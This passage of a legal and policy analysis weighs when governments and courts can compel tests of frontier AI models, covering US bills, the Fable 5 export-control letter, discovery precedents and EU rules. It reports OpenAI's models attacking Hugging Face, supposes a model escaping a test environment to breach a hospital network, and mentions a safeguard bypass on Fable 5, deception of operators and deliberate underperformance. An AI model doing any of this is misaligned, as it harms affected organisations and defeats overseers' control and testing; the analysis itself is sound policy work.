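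Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Sexton explains that an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Under the bill, evidence about a particular model would be used only to decide whether to stop it, and that evidence would come from a private auditor. Sexton's main criticism is that neither text requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

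The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face added to the demand for emergency powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a House proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, a month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee vote on it in September.

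Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-point framework in October that includes compulsory testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards, and models subject to them would undergo "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Independent auditors would check compliance. Systems that showed dangerous capabilities in routine tests would get closer scrutiny, including more intrusive tests. A committee aide suggested that government specialists might test whether models help with biological weapons, while outside groups tested whether they deceive their operators.

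Cantwell's framework is not yet a bill and leaves penalties for later negotiation. The table compares it with the other instruments.

| Instrument | Trigger | Tester | Showing about the particular model | Time limit | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer opts in and the model meets a classified cyber threshold | Federal agencies | Performance on classified tests | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access | No penalty for declining |
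| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 operations in training | Department of Energy | None | None | At least $1 million a day; no deployment without taking part |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release, or substantial modification, of a covered model | NSA | None | 30 days, plus 30 | Release generally depends on following recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Cantwell framework | The model falls under NIST's standards | Government and outside groups | None for routine tests; dangerous capabilities bring closer review | Continuous testing | Undecided, possibly civil or criminal penalties |
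| Great American AI Act draft | The developer belongs to the regulated class | Private auditors overseen by the Commerce Department | None | Two audits a year | Audits and incident reports take the place of a compelled test |

None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The American AI Security Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence. MeriTalk reports that the act was announced on 18 September and formally introduced on 10 November. This is probably right, although New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* gives 18 September as the date of introduction.

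Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. That may be easier in the next Congress, because the Democrats' victory in November puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee that received S. 2938, and Gottheimer will be in the House majority.

### Powers the government already has

Without a new law, the president would have to find the power to compel tests in statutes written for other purposes. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) consider three such statutes and quickly dismiss two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either to make American companies submit models for review would stretch the text further than courts would probably accept.

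The Defense Production Act is more plausible. Congress passed it in 1950 so that the government could obtain what it needed for national defence, and President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order on AI testing that Trump later rescinded. Title I lets the president require companies to prioritise defence contracts, and Title III lets him offer loans and grants for critical materials. Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their "books, records and properties".

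An official could argue that a model is property and that testing it is a form of inspection. Ball and Frazier reply that the Act's inspection power exists mainly to find weak points in the supply of goods for national defence, and that compelled access to a model is not a clear use of that power. They seem right about tests in which government experts spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave. The Act would more easily support a demand for results the developer already has, because that is much closer to inspecting records.

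The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian testing body, can't fill the gap. The executive branch created it inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI therefore depends on agreements with developers for access and on the commerce secretary to keep it in its present form. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million.

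The Great American AI Act draft would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, nearly seven times its present budget. CAISI would evaluate models but issue only voluntary standards. S. 3952, a Senate bill that Cantwell co-sponsored, would also write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. The two bills that would make tests mandatory would put other agencies in charge, the Department of Energy under S. 2938 and the NSA under the American AI Security Act. Congress may therefore strengthen CAISI, which has the most experience of testing commercial models, but give another agency the power to require tests.

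### The export-control letter

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected. On 12 June Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

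The letter did not demand a test, but it shows how much evidence officials thought they needed to take a far more drastic step. They acted less than a day after hearing from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' sources, Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had got around the model's safeguards and reached capabilities that threatened national security.

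Anthropic disputes that description. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company says other public models could also find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

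Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but an outside expert who read Amazon's paper agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, said in Ma (2026), *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, that the researchers had used the kind of prompts that defenders need. Her view carries some weight, although Anthropic showed her the paper. However, Anthropic later added a filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and accepted that it would flag more harmless requests. Either the company thought the technique was worth stopping after all, or it needed to satisfy the government.

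Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But News Times (2026) reported that Lutnick gave no basis for considering the restrictions necessary. Both accounts can be true if the letter named a risk but left out the facts behind it, which is also how Anthropic describes it.

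Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended the decision before a House committee. In testimony reported by S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require.

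Kessler's account conflicts with Sexton's, in which the order was not based on any systematic evaluation. CAISI appears to have tested Fable 5 before the letter. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which would be weak grounds for a ban. CAISI may separately have found that the underlying model was very capable. The administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders can't check. The timing suggests that Amazon's report prompted the letter, and that any government evaluation was either done earlier for another purpose or rushed.

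Members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department on 18 June for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind its export controls on AI models, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. The legal questions were serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere.

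An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June, before any final ruling, the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, noting that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners the same day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. If the withdrawal leaves the court with nothing to decide, officials could try the same legal theory again.

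Under EU law, the test comes before any request to reduce a systemic risk, whereas the US government first restricted the models and then negotiated over safeguards.

The episode also makes the voluntary programme harder to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the route in Trump's order. A developer that refuses a test risks a licence requirement, and officials have not had to say publicly what evidence they would need to impose one. They may therefore be able to get a test by asking for it, without setting a threshold.

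### Should testing be compulsory?

Sexton argues for mandatory vetting in a assessment for Third Way, a centrist think tank. The United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and he sees no reason to treat the most powerful AI models differently. Under a voluntary system, a company can withdraw at any time. Rep. Josh Gottheimer makes a similar point in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*. Anthropic cooperated with the government over Mythos, he argues, but nobody can rely on every developer to do the same.

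Ball and Frazier think companies have good enough reasons to cooperate without a mandate. No developer wants to be known for skipping federal tests shortly before its model helps cause a wave of cyberattacks. They propose that CAISI test models for two or three weeks before release and pass its findings to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA's director judged a significant incident likely and imminent, the agency could use an existing federal fund to help local governments and businesses prepare. Officials would have to guard what they learned, or companies would stop sharing it.

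This plan is practical for cyber risks because it gives defenders time to fix their systems even if nobody blocks the model. Its weakness is that it relies on reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to lose from skipping a test, but a little-known company has less, and a developer that keeps a model for internal use may not expect anyone to find out. Two or three weeks is also short by Charnock and colleagues' estimate.

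Ball and Frazier also argue that a mandatory review would probably be unlawful. That objection is strong against a mandate the president imposes alone but much weaker against an Act of Congress, though an Act would still have to respect the constitutional limits on searches. They add that cooperation is the best way for companies to avoid compulsory rules. If so, voluntary testing works partly because Congress might make testing compulsory, and companies could lose interest once that threat faded.

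A better argument against mandatory testing is that officials may abuse it. Sexton accepts much of this, and warns that giving an agency control over releases could invite White House interference. He also warns that regulators can take years to act, while companies release new models every few months. But he argues that the government already has a veto in practice and uses it through improvised orders. A statute could at least make its decisions predictable and apply the same rules to every company.

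That answer works only if the statute replaces the improvised powers. S. 2938 does not mention export controls, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter after a developer had complied with the bill. After the June letter, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might keep more models in-house and become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government, according to Ma. Mandatory testing would limit the second problem, but a company that expects punishment for bad results will still volunteer as little as it can.

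Congress could reduce the scope for abuse by separating the test from the decision on release, as S. 2938 largely does. The public would then depend on someone other than the tester to act on alarming results. The American AI Security Act offers more protection against a dangerous release, but it gives the NSA much more power over a company's business. Starting a test without evidence is easier to justify when the test leads only to a report than when it can keep a product off the market.

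## What must a private litigant show before a court orders a test?

In the United States, a private litigant must base the lawsuit on plausible facts and show that the test is relevant to the dispute, whereas the bills in Congress would let officials test a model with no evidence against it. Courts require little more before letting one side test the other's machinery or data, but much more before letting it examine the other's body, destroy evidence or read secret source code. In the EU, people injured by a defective product now have a right to evidence once they make their claim plausible, though that right may not extend to new tests.

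### Getting as far as discovery

Suppose a hospital believes an AI model broke into its network and sues the developer for failing to contain the model. The developer will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the complaint survives only if the facts it alleges make the developer's liability plausible, meaning more than merely possible but not necessarily probable. The hospital would have a good chance if it traced the intrusion to the developer's servers, but its complaint would fail if it alleged only that the model is powerful and that someone attacked the hospital.

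The litigant's showing must be specific to the case, but it can be modest, because the judge assumes at this stage that the alleged facts are true. Those facts must concern the developer's responsibility for a particular harm, so nobody can sue merely because a model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

The hospital can then use discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other before trial. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit.

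Several of these factors would favour the hospital, because the developer holds nearly all the information about its model and can usually afford to produce it. But the hospital still couldn't test whether the model can help design a pathogen, because that has nothing to do with the intrusion. A private litigant can test only for what is relevant to its claim, even when the rules require no further evidence.

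### Testing an opponent's property and data

Rule 34 allows a party to inspect, copy, test or sample documents, stored data and physical objects that the other side controls. A model's weights are stored data, so the wording is wide enough to cover a request to run the model. The rule also lets a party enter the other side's premises to test property or observe an operation there, which would suit an expert working on the developer's servers.

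The hospital would first send the developer a request, and would not need the judge's permission to do so. In *Krekstein v. McDonald's Corporation* (2022), a dispute over tests on a notebook, a federal court in Pennsylvania said that such a request must describe the item with "reasonable particularity" and specify a reasonable time, place and manner for the test. A demand for "access to the model for evaluation" would probably be too vague. The developer normally has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, the hospital can ask the judge to compel the test.

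Until 1970, Rule 34 required a party to show good cause, meaning a specific need for the item beyond its relevance to the case. The committee that drafts the federal rules removed the requirement because it had protected people unevenly and because lawyers often exchanged documents without going to court anyway. A party now needs no special reason to make a request, and it is up to the other side to object.

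The committee was more cautious about computers. It made clear in 2006 that parties could test and sample electronic data, but added a note that this did not create a routine right of direct access to an opponent's information system. Such access might be justified in some circumstances, but courts should guard against undue intrusion. A companion note in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure deals with written questions that a party could answer by opening its records to its opponent. If the opponent could find the records only by going into the party's system, the party may work out the answer itself.

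A developer would no doubt rely on these notes. It could offer to run the hospital's prompts on its own servers and send back the results, without giving the hospital's expert access to the model. That might be a fair compromise for a simple question, such as whether the model produces a certain exploit when asked. It would work less well if the expert needs to follow up promising answers or suspects that the developer has configured the model to underperform.

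The developer could also argue that the test would reveal trade secrets. Rule 26 lets a judge block disclosure of a trade secret or limit who sees it, but the developer has to show good cause. If the developer shows that disclosure would be harmful, courts generally ask the other side to show that it needs the secret for its case. A trade secret objection can therefore raise the threshold for a test, although Rule 34 itself sets no special one.

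### Examining a person

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure give people more protection than property. Under the current Rule 35, one party can have another physically or mentally examined only if a judge orders it, the other party's condition is "in controversy" and there is good cause. The order must name the examiner and specify the time, place, manner, conditions and scope of the examination.

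The Supreme Court explained these requirements in *Schlagenhauf v. Holder* (1964), a case that began when a Greyhound bus hit the back of a tractor-trailer. Injured passengers sued Greyhound, its driver, Robert Schlagenhauf, and the owners of the tractor and the trailer. Greyhound blamed the other vehicle. The tractor's owner, Contract Carriers, replied that Schlagenhauf was "not mentally or physically capable" of driving a bus. Contract Carriers and the trailer's owner then asked the judge to have him examined.

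The two companies wanted one examination each in internal medicine, ophthalmology, neurology and psychiatry. They suggested nine doctors for the judge to choose from. The judge held no hearing and ordered Schlagenhauf to see all nine. He later corrected the order to four examinations, but the Supreme Court still took the mistake as a sign of how little thought he had given the order.

The evidence came from an affidavit by Contract Carriers' lawyer. Schlagenhauf had admitted seeing red lights for 10 to 15 seconds before the crash, but he had not slowed down or changed course. Another witness had seen the trailer's lights from at least half a mile away. Schlagenhauf had been in a similar rear-end collision before. The trailer's owner separately alleged that Schlagenhauf's eyesight was impaired.

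Justice Arthur Goldberg, writing for the majority, held that a court can order the examination of a defendant as well as a plaintiff. The order in this case was apparently the first against a defendant in any reported federal case under the rule. But Goldberg found that the companies had not justified the four examinations. Relevance wasn't enough, because all discovery already had to be relevant, and the rule's "good cause" requirement would have added nothing. Nor was it enough to make unsupported allegations in the pleadings, the documents in which each side states its case. Goldberg feared that examinations would become routine if a general charge of negligence could justify them, since Americans had about 11.5 million car accidents in 1963.

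To meet the "in controversy" requirement, the party seeking the examination must show that the particular condition is "really and genuinely" in dispute, so a claim that Schlagenhauf drove badly did not put his mental health in controversy. To show good cause, the party must justify each examination separately, because a good reason to test someone's eyes may not justify a psychiatric examination. The judge should also consider whether the party could get the information another way. The Court described the two requirements as related, and the same evidence will often help to meet both.

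This reasoning ruled out most of the examinations the companies wanted after the crash. Nothing in the record suggested a mental or neurological illness, and the internal medicine examination was so broad that it could have included blood tests and stomach X-rays. But there was a specific allegation about Schlagenhauf's vision, and some evidence to support it. Goldberg wrote that the Court would have hesitated to set aside an order for the eye examination alone. The Court sent the whole order back for reconsideration.

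A party seeking an examination must show far less than it would need to win its case, and affidavits may be enough without a hearing. Sometimes the pleadings alone are enough. A plaintiff who claims damages for a back injury puts that injury in controversy and gives the defendant good cause to have a doctor examine her. The same applies to a defendant who relies on his own condition as a defence.

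Justice Hugo Black disagreed about the evidence. When a driver twice runs into a vehicle in plain sight, he argued, people will naturally ask whether the man is "blind or crazy", and Schlagenhauf had never denied that something was wrong with him. Black was right that the crash called for an explanation, but it did not show which kind of doctor should examine Schlagenhauf, and even Black thought the order too broad. Justice William Douglas, by contrast, worried that doctors hired by the other side would look for anything that made a defendant seem unfit, and he thought a paid doctor could find something wrong with almost anyone.

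Douglas's concern applies to AI models. A skilled tester with enough time can usually get any large model to do something alarming that may have little to do with the reason for the test. *Schlagenhauf* addresses this by matching each examination to a suspected condition. The attack on Hugging Face would then be good evidence for testing whether OpenAI's models can break into networks and escape from test environments, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether they can help someone make a pathogen.

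Judges still apply the rule unevenly, according to the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers. The association asked for changes in its *Proposed Amendment to Rule 35* (2026) after extensive complaints about discrepancies between courts. It has an interest in tighter rules because its members' clients are usually the people being examined. Still, some inconsistency is likely whenever judges decide case by case how much need is enough.

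The consequences of refusing an examination are also limited. Under Rule 37, a judge can't hold someone in contempt for refusing, but can count the refusal against them in the lawsuit, for example by treating the disputed fact as proved. The daily fines in S. 2938 for refusing to take part in testing are far harsher.

### Tests that destroy the evidence

A test can also permanently change the thing it examines. Naresh Mirchandani fell when a folding ladder collapsed. He and Cheryelona Mirchandani sued the manufacturer and Home Depot, which had sold them the ladder. They believed a locking bolt in one of the hinges was too soft to stay in place, and their experts wanted to polish the bolt, measure its hardness and cut out a section to study under a microscope.

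Magistrate Judge Beth Gesner allowed this in *Mirchandani v. Home Depot* (2006), which a New York federal court later called the leading case on destructive testing in *Bozick v. Conagra Foods* (2020). Gesner drew four questions from earlier decisions:

1. Is the test reasonable, necessary and relevant to proving the case of the party that wants it?
2. Would it make it harder for the other side to present its evidence, or harm it in some other way?
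3. Could the party get the same evidence by a less harmful method?
4. Are there enough safeguards to limit the harm?

The necessity requirement is stricter for a destructive test than for ordinary discovery. The evidence must be integral to the case, so a party can't destroy part of an object just to strengthen an expert opinion it already has. Gesner cited an earlier decision that stopped the US patent office from destructively testing an applicant's invention, because officials didn't need such a test to find out whether it worked.

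The defendants also argued that the Mirchandanis' theory was too speculative to justify a test. Gesner rejected this, writing that "plaintiffs need not prove their case for the opportunity to prove their case". The defendants' experts thought the test would show nothing useful, but she gave their opinion no weight at such an early stage. The same reasoning would apply to testing an AI model, since a court can require a litigant to show that a test is necessary without requiring proof of what it will find.

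The defendants proposed either photographing the bolt inside the hinge with a borescope, a thin camera for narrow spaces, or cutting only the end of the bolt. Gesner rejected the first because a photograph can't show how hard the bolt is, and the second because the end might not have been typical of the rest. She gave the defendants' loss little weight, since they had already filmed people climbing the ladder without it collapsing and could show the jury the films. They could also attend the testing, which would follow a detailed written protocol.

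Testing doesn't destroy an AI model, because the developer keeps its copy. But a court can't restore secrecy once an expert has learned how the model works or a thief has stolen the weights. Gesner's four questions would therefore suit white-box testing well. A court applying them would consider whether the tester needs to look inside the model and whether a less intrusive method would answer the same question. It would also consider safeguards when deciding whether to allow the test.

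### Source code worth protecting

The nearest American precedent for that kind of access concerns software. Viacom and other copyright owners sued YouTube and its parent, Google, for at least $1 billion, claiming that the two companies had encouraged users to upload pirated films and television programmes. The plaintiffs asked for the source code of the search function, which YouTube shared with Google's main search engine. They hoped to show that the companies had designed it to help people find pirated videos.

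In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), Judge Louis Stanton refused to order Google to show the plaintiffs its search code. A Google engineer had sworn that nobody had designed the search to favour pirated material, and the plaintiffs argued that reading the code was the best way to check. The code had taken more than a thousand person-years to write, and someone who read it could quickly grasp its design and pass it to competitors. Stanton thought Google shouldn't have to take that risk "merely to allay speculation", and he wanted a plausible showing that the engineer's denial was false. The parties had already agreed on extensive confidentiality rules, but he considered them "not as safe as nondisclosure".

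The plaintiffs also wanted the code for Video ID, a program that compared uploaded videos with samples supplied by copyright owners. They said it would show what YouTube could be doing to stop infringement. Stanton refused that too, partly because the plaintiffs could learn how the program worked by using and observing it, and by reading patent applications and technical papers. They could also show what a filter could do by other means. The same reasoning would favor trying black-box testing of an AI model before asking for its weights.

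The judge did order the companies to hand over other material they wanted to keep. YouTube had to produce its viewing logs, about 12 terabytes of data that included users' login names and internet addresses, because they could show whether pirated videos attracted more viewers than lawful ones. It also had to produce copies of all the videos it had removed, which numbered in the millions. But he refused further data on all the videos on the site, at least until the plaintiffs had used the other material and found it insufficient. He was willing to order large disclosures when the plaintiffs had a clear use for the information, but he required evidence before ordering disclosure of the source code, which was far more valuable to a competitor.

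Stanton's test for the search code is hard to meet when only the code could reveal the truth. An AI developer might swear that its model can't carry out a cyberattack, and an outsider might be unable to disprove this without testing the model. But the plaintiffs in *Viacom* could at least have used YouTube's search to look for signs that it favoured pirated videos, and brought those to the judge. A similar approach could work for a publicly released model, though its safety filters would hide some abilities. It would be of little use for a model that the developer keeps private.

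### What courts have ordered from AI companies

Courts have ordered AI companies to disclose large amounts of data in copyright cases. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November, she ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

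OpenAI had offered to search those conversations itself and produce only the ones that involved the publishers' work. Wang refused, because conversations that copied none of that work could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He found that she had taken users' privacy into account and that the law did not require her to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. In a separate case brought by music publishers, a magistrate judge in California ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million prompts and answers.

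These orders resemble the one for viewing logs in *Viacom*. The publishers had to explain how the records bore on the dispute, but not show that any particular conversation contained copied text. Stein's ruling also shows that US discovery has no general requirement to exhaust less intrusive methods first. A judge weighs whether a less intrusive method is available, but may still choose the more intrusive one.

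Training data needs tighter control, because companies spend heavily on collecting it and keep its composition secret. In a case brought by authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the other side's lawyers and experts inspect its training data on a secured computer without an internet connection. The same arrangement could work for a dangerous-capability test that requires inside access, but a company is more likely to agree to it when a judge might otherwise impose terms it likes less.

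Anyone can test a public chatbot by typing questions into it, and the *Times* did so before it sued. Its complaint came with 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such results. A developer can make a similar objection to any dangerous-capability test, by saying that ordinary users would never try so hard. This objection is weaker in a weapons case than in a copyright case, because someone trying to build a weapon may well make tens of thousands of attempts.

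The *Times* later wanted to run more extensive tests under a formal inspection protocol, but the parties disagreed about who should pay. OpenAI offered to cover the first $15,000 of queries at retail prices, after which the two sides would share the cost. The publishers estimated that they needed about $800,000. A limit like OpenAI's could make a test useless even after the developer had agreed to testing in principle. An order to test a model should therefore set the number of queries as well as the type of access.

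All these orders and agreements concern copying. A judge deciding whether a model can attack a network or help a weapons maker will find them useful mainly for procedure, such as secure rooms, sampling and the removal of personal details. They give little guidance on how strong the evidence of danger should be.

### The EU's right to evidence

Many European legal systems have nothing like American discovery, so an injured person may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses this problem. It treats software, including AI models, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December.

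Under Article 9, a person who claims compensation in court must present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The claimant must show more than in a US complaint, because they need some evidence as well as allegations, but how much is uncertain. In *Product risks today*, the law firm Freshfields writes that member states still need to clarify whether a logically coherent claim is enough, and how precisely the claimant must identify the evidence.

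Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court must consider the legitimate interests of everyone involved, including third parties, particularly in protecting trade secrets. It can order measures to keep a secret confidential during and after the case. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which would help a claimant facing thousands of pages of training records.

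But Article 9 is about evidence, and a compelled test would create new evidence. Freshfields notes that a court may order a defendant to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it already has. Running a model for three weeks to see whether it can break into a simulated network goes well beyond that. A claimant who wanted such a test would probably have to rely on national rules about court experts or inspections.

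The directive partly makes up for this by easing the claimant's burden of proof. If the defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to produce, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut the presumption, and the claimant still has to prove the damage. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A claimant may therefore win without examining the model, and the developer has a strong reason to offer good tests of its own.

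It is sensible to let a developer that values its secrets more than winning the lawsuit withhold the model's weights and accept that the court will presume a defect. This approach works less well against catastrophic risks, because a presumption only helps decide who pays after someone has been harmed, without establishing what the model can do.

The right is also limited. Only natural persons can claim, so the hospital in the earlier example couldn't use it, although a patient injured when its systems failed might. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The developer of an unreleased model that escaped from a test environment could raise that defence, and might similarly dispute the Commission's power to test the model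 under the AI Act.

### Which rule is closest to a dangerous-capability test?

Rule 34 is the closest match for a test that only queries the model. The tester examines something the developer owns, the test does not damage the model, and the answers reveal little about its design. A private litigant would usually have to show only that such a test is relevant and proportionate. The test would be run on secure premises if the developer had to switch off the model's safeguards.

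White-box testing is closer to *Viacom*. Like Google's search code, weights are very expensive to produce and easy to copy, and a rival could use them immediately. A judge following *Viacom* would expect some evidence that the developer's account of its model was wrong, and would first ask whether querying the model could settle the matter. The *Mirchandani* standard is slightly easier to meet. The tester would have to show that access to the model's internals was necessary and adequately protected, but not that the developer was probably lying. That standard fits better when only the test can reveal the danger.

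The main reason for protecting people from Rule 35 examinations does not apply to dangerous-capability tests, although both are examinations by an outside specialist who may find more than he was sent to look for. A medical examination intrudes on someone's body or mind, and the person may find it painful or humiliating even if the doctor never tells anyone the results. Sending a model ten thousand prompts does nothing like that to its developer. Human privacy is at stake only when the tester also wants records of what users typed, and a court can deal with those separately, as Wang did by having OpenAI remove identifying details.

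The developer's interest is in keeping valuable information from competitors and thieves. The strength of that interest depends on how much access the tester gets, but Rule 35 requires good cause for both a simple eye test and a psychiatric examination. Applying the whole rule to AI testing would therefore give developers too much protection when a tester only needs to send the model simple queries. If the tester needs access to the weights, good cause alone might not protect developers enough, because a tester could have an excellent reason to inspect the weights and still use an insecure computer.

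A judge could apply *Schlagenhauf*'s requirement of a separate reason for each examination to a company's software as easily as to a bus driver. Someone who wants to test a model for cyberattacks, pathogen design and deception should be able to give a reason for each of the three tests. A developer can also put its model's abilities in controversy itself. If it defends a lawsuit by saying that its model couldn't have carried out an attack, it has little ground for refusing a test of that claim.

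None of these rules was designed for a model that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A private lawsuit begins with a particular injury, and the judge can assess every request against it. Before a model's release there is no such injury, so no one can determine which tests are relevant unless the law says which dangers the tester may look for. Without that limit, the tester's remit can be too broad, as in S. 2938. A short statutory list of dangerous capabilities would help limit the tests, much as the claim limits requests in court.

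## What does US law require before an agency investigates or inspects a business?

A federal agency with the right statutory power can demand a company's records without evidence that the company broke the law. The agency usually needs a warrant to enter the company's premises without consent, but it can get one by showing that it chose the company under a neutral plan, such as visiting every factory of a certain type once a year. Neither rule requires anyone to have been hurt, so both suit an unreleased AI model better than the rules for private lawsuits do.

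No US court appears to have decided whether the government can compel a test of an AI model. A judge would have to reason from cases about other businesses, such as salt producers, junkyards and hotels.

### Demanding records

An administrative subpoena is an agency's order to produce information, issued without a judge's approval. If a company refuses, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce the order, and the judge then checks a short list of conditions.

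In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), federal officials wanted newspaper publishers' records to check whether the publishers were obeying the law on wages and hours. The publishers said the officials first had to prove that the law covered them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because coverage was one of the things the officials were trying to find out. If the law authorises the inquiry and the records are relevant, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects a company in this situation only against demands that are too vague or broad, according to the official summary on Justia. A developer that refused to hand over training records because its model was below a compute threshold would probably lose for the same reason as the publishers.

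The Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) allowed an agency to check on companies it had no particular reason to suspect. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered 20 salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and they had reported complying. More than four years later, the commission demanded new reports covering all their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Two companies refused and called the demand a "fishing expedition".

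In United States v. Morton Salt Co. (1950), salt producers objected that the Federal Trade Commission was fishing for evidence of violations when it ordered them to file reports. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Supreme Court, assumed that it was and still ruled against them. He compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or "just because it wants assurance" that there hasn't been one. The commission would have needed some evidence of a probable violation if it had asked a court to order the reports, because courts exist to settle disputes and have no investigators. Congress gives agencies staff to investigate. An agency's demand is lawful if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

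The salt companies had to write the reports the commission wanted, so an agency can sometimes make a company produce new information as well as hand over existing files. But the Court said an agency could not demand as a "report" something Congress would not have meant by the word. An order to spend three weeks attacking a simulated network and write up the results could well fail that test. The Court also expected a company that finds a demand excessive to ask the agency for better terms before going to court, which neither salt company had done.

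*United States v. Powell* (1964) applied similar reasoning to taxes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to re-examine a laundry company's records for years in which it could claim more tax only if there had been fraud. The Court held that the IRS could do this without probable cause to suspect fraud, as long as it showed that it had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to that purpose, that it did not already have the information, and that it had followed its own procedures. The Court also said that judges should refuse to enforce a summons meant to harass someone or to put pressure on them in another dispute. Under *United States v. Clarke* (2014), a company that suspects bad faith can question the officials only if it offers specific facts to support its suspicion.

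An agency that wants to test AI models would easily meet most of these conditions, but authority would be the hardest. A judge who shared Ball and Frazier's doubts about using the Defense Production Act for model tests would decide the case on authority, without considering whether the test was relevant.

### Entering premises

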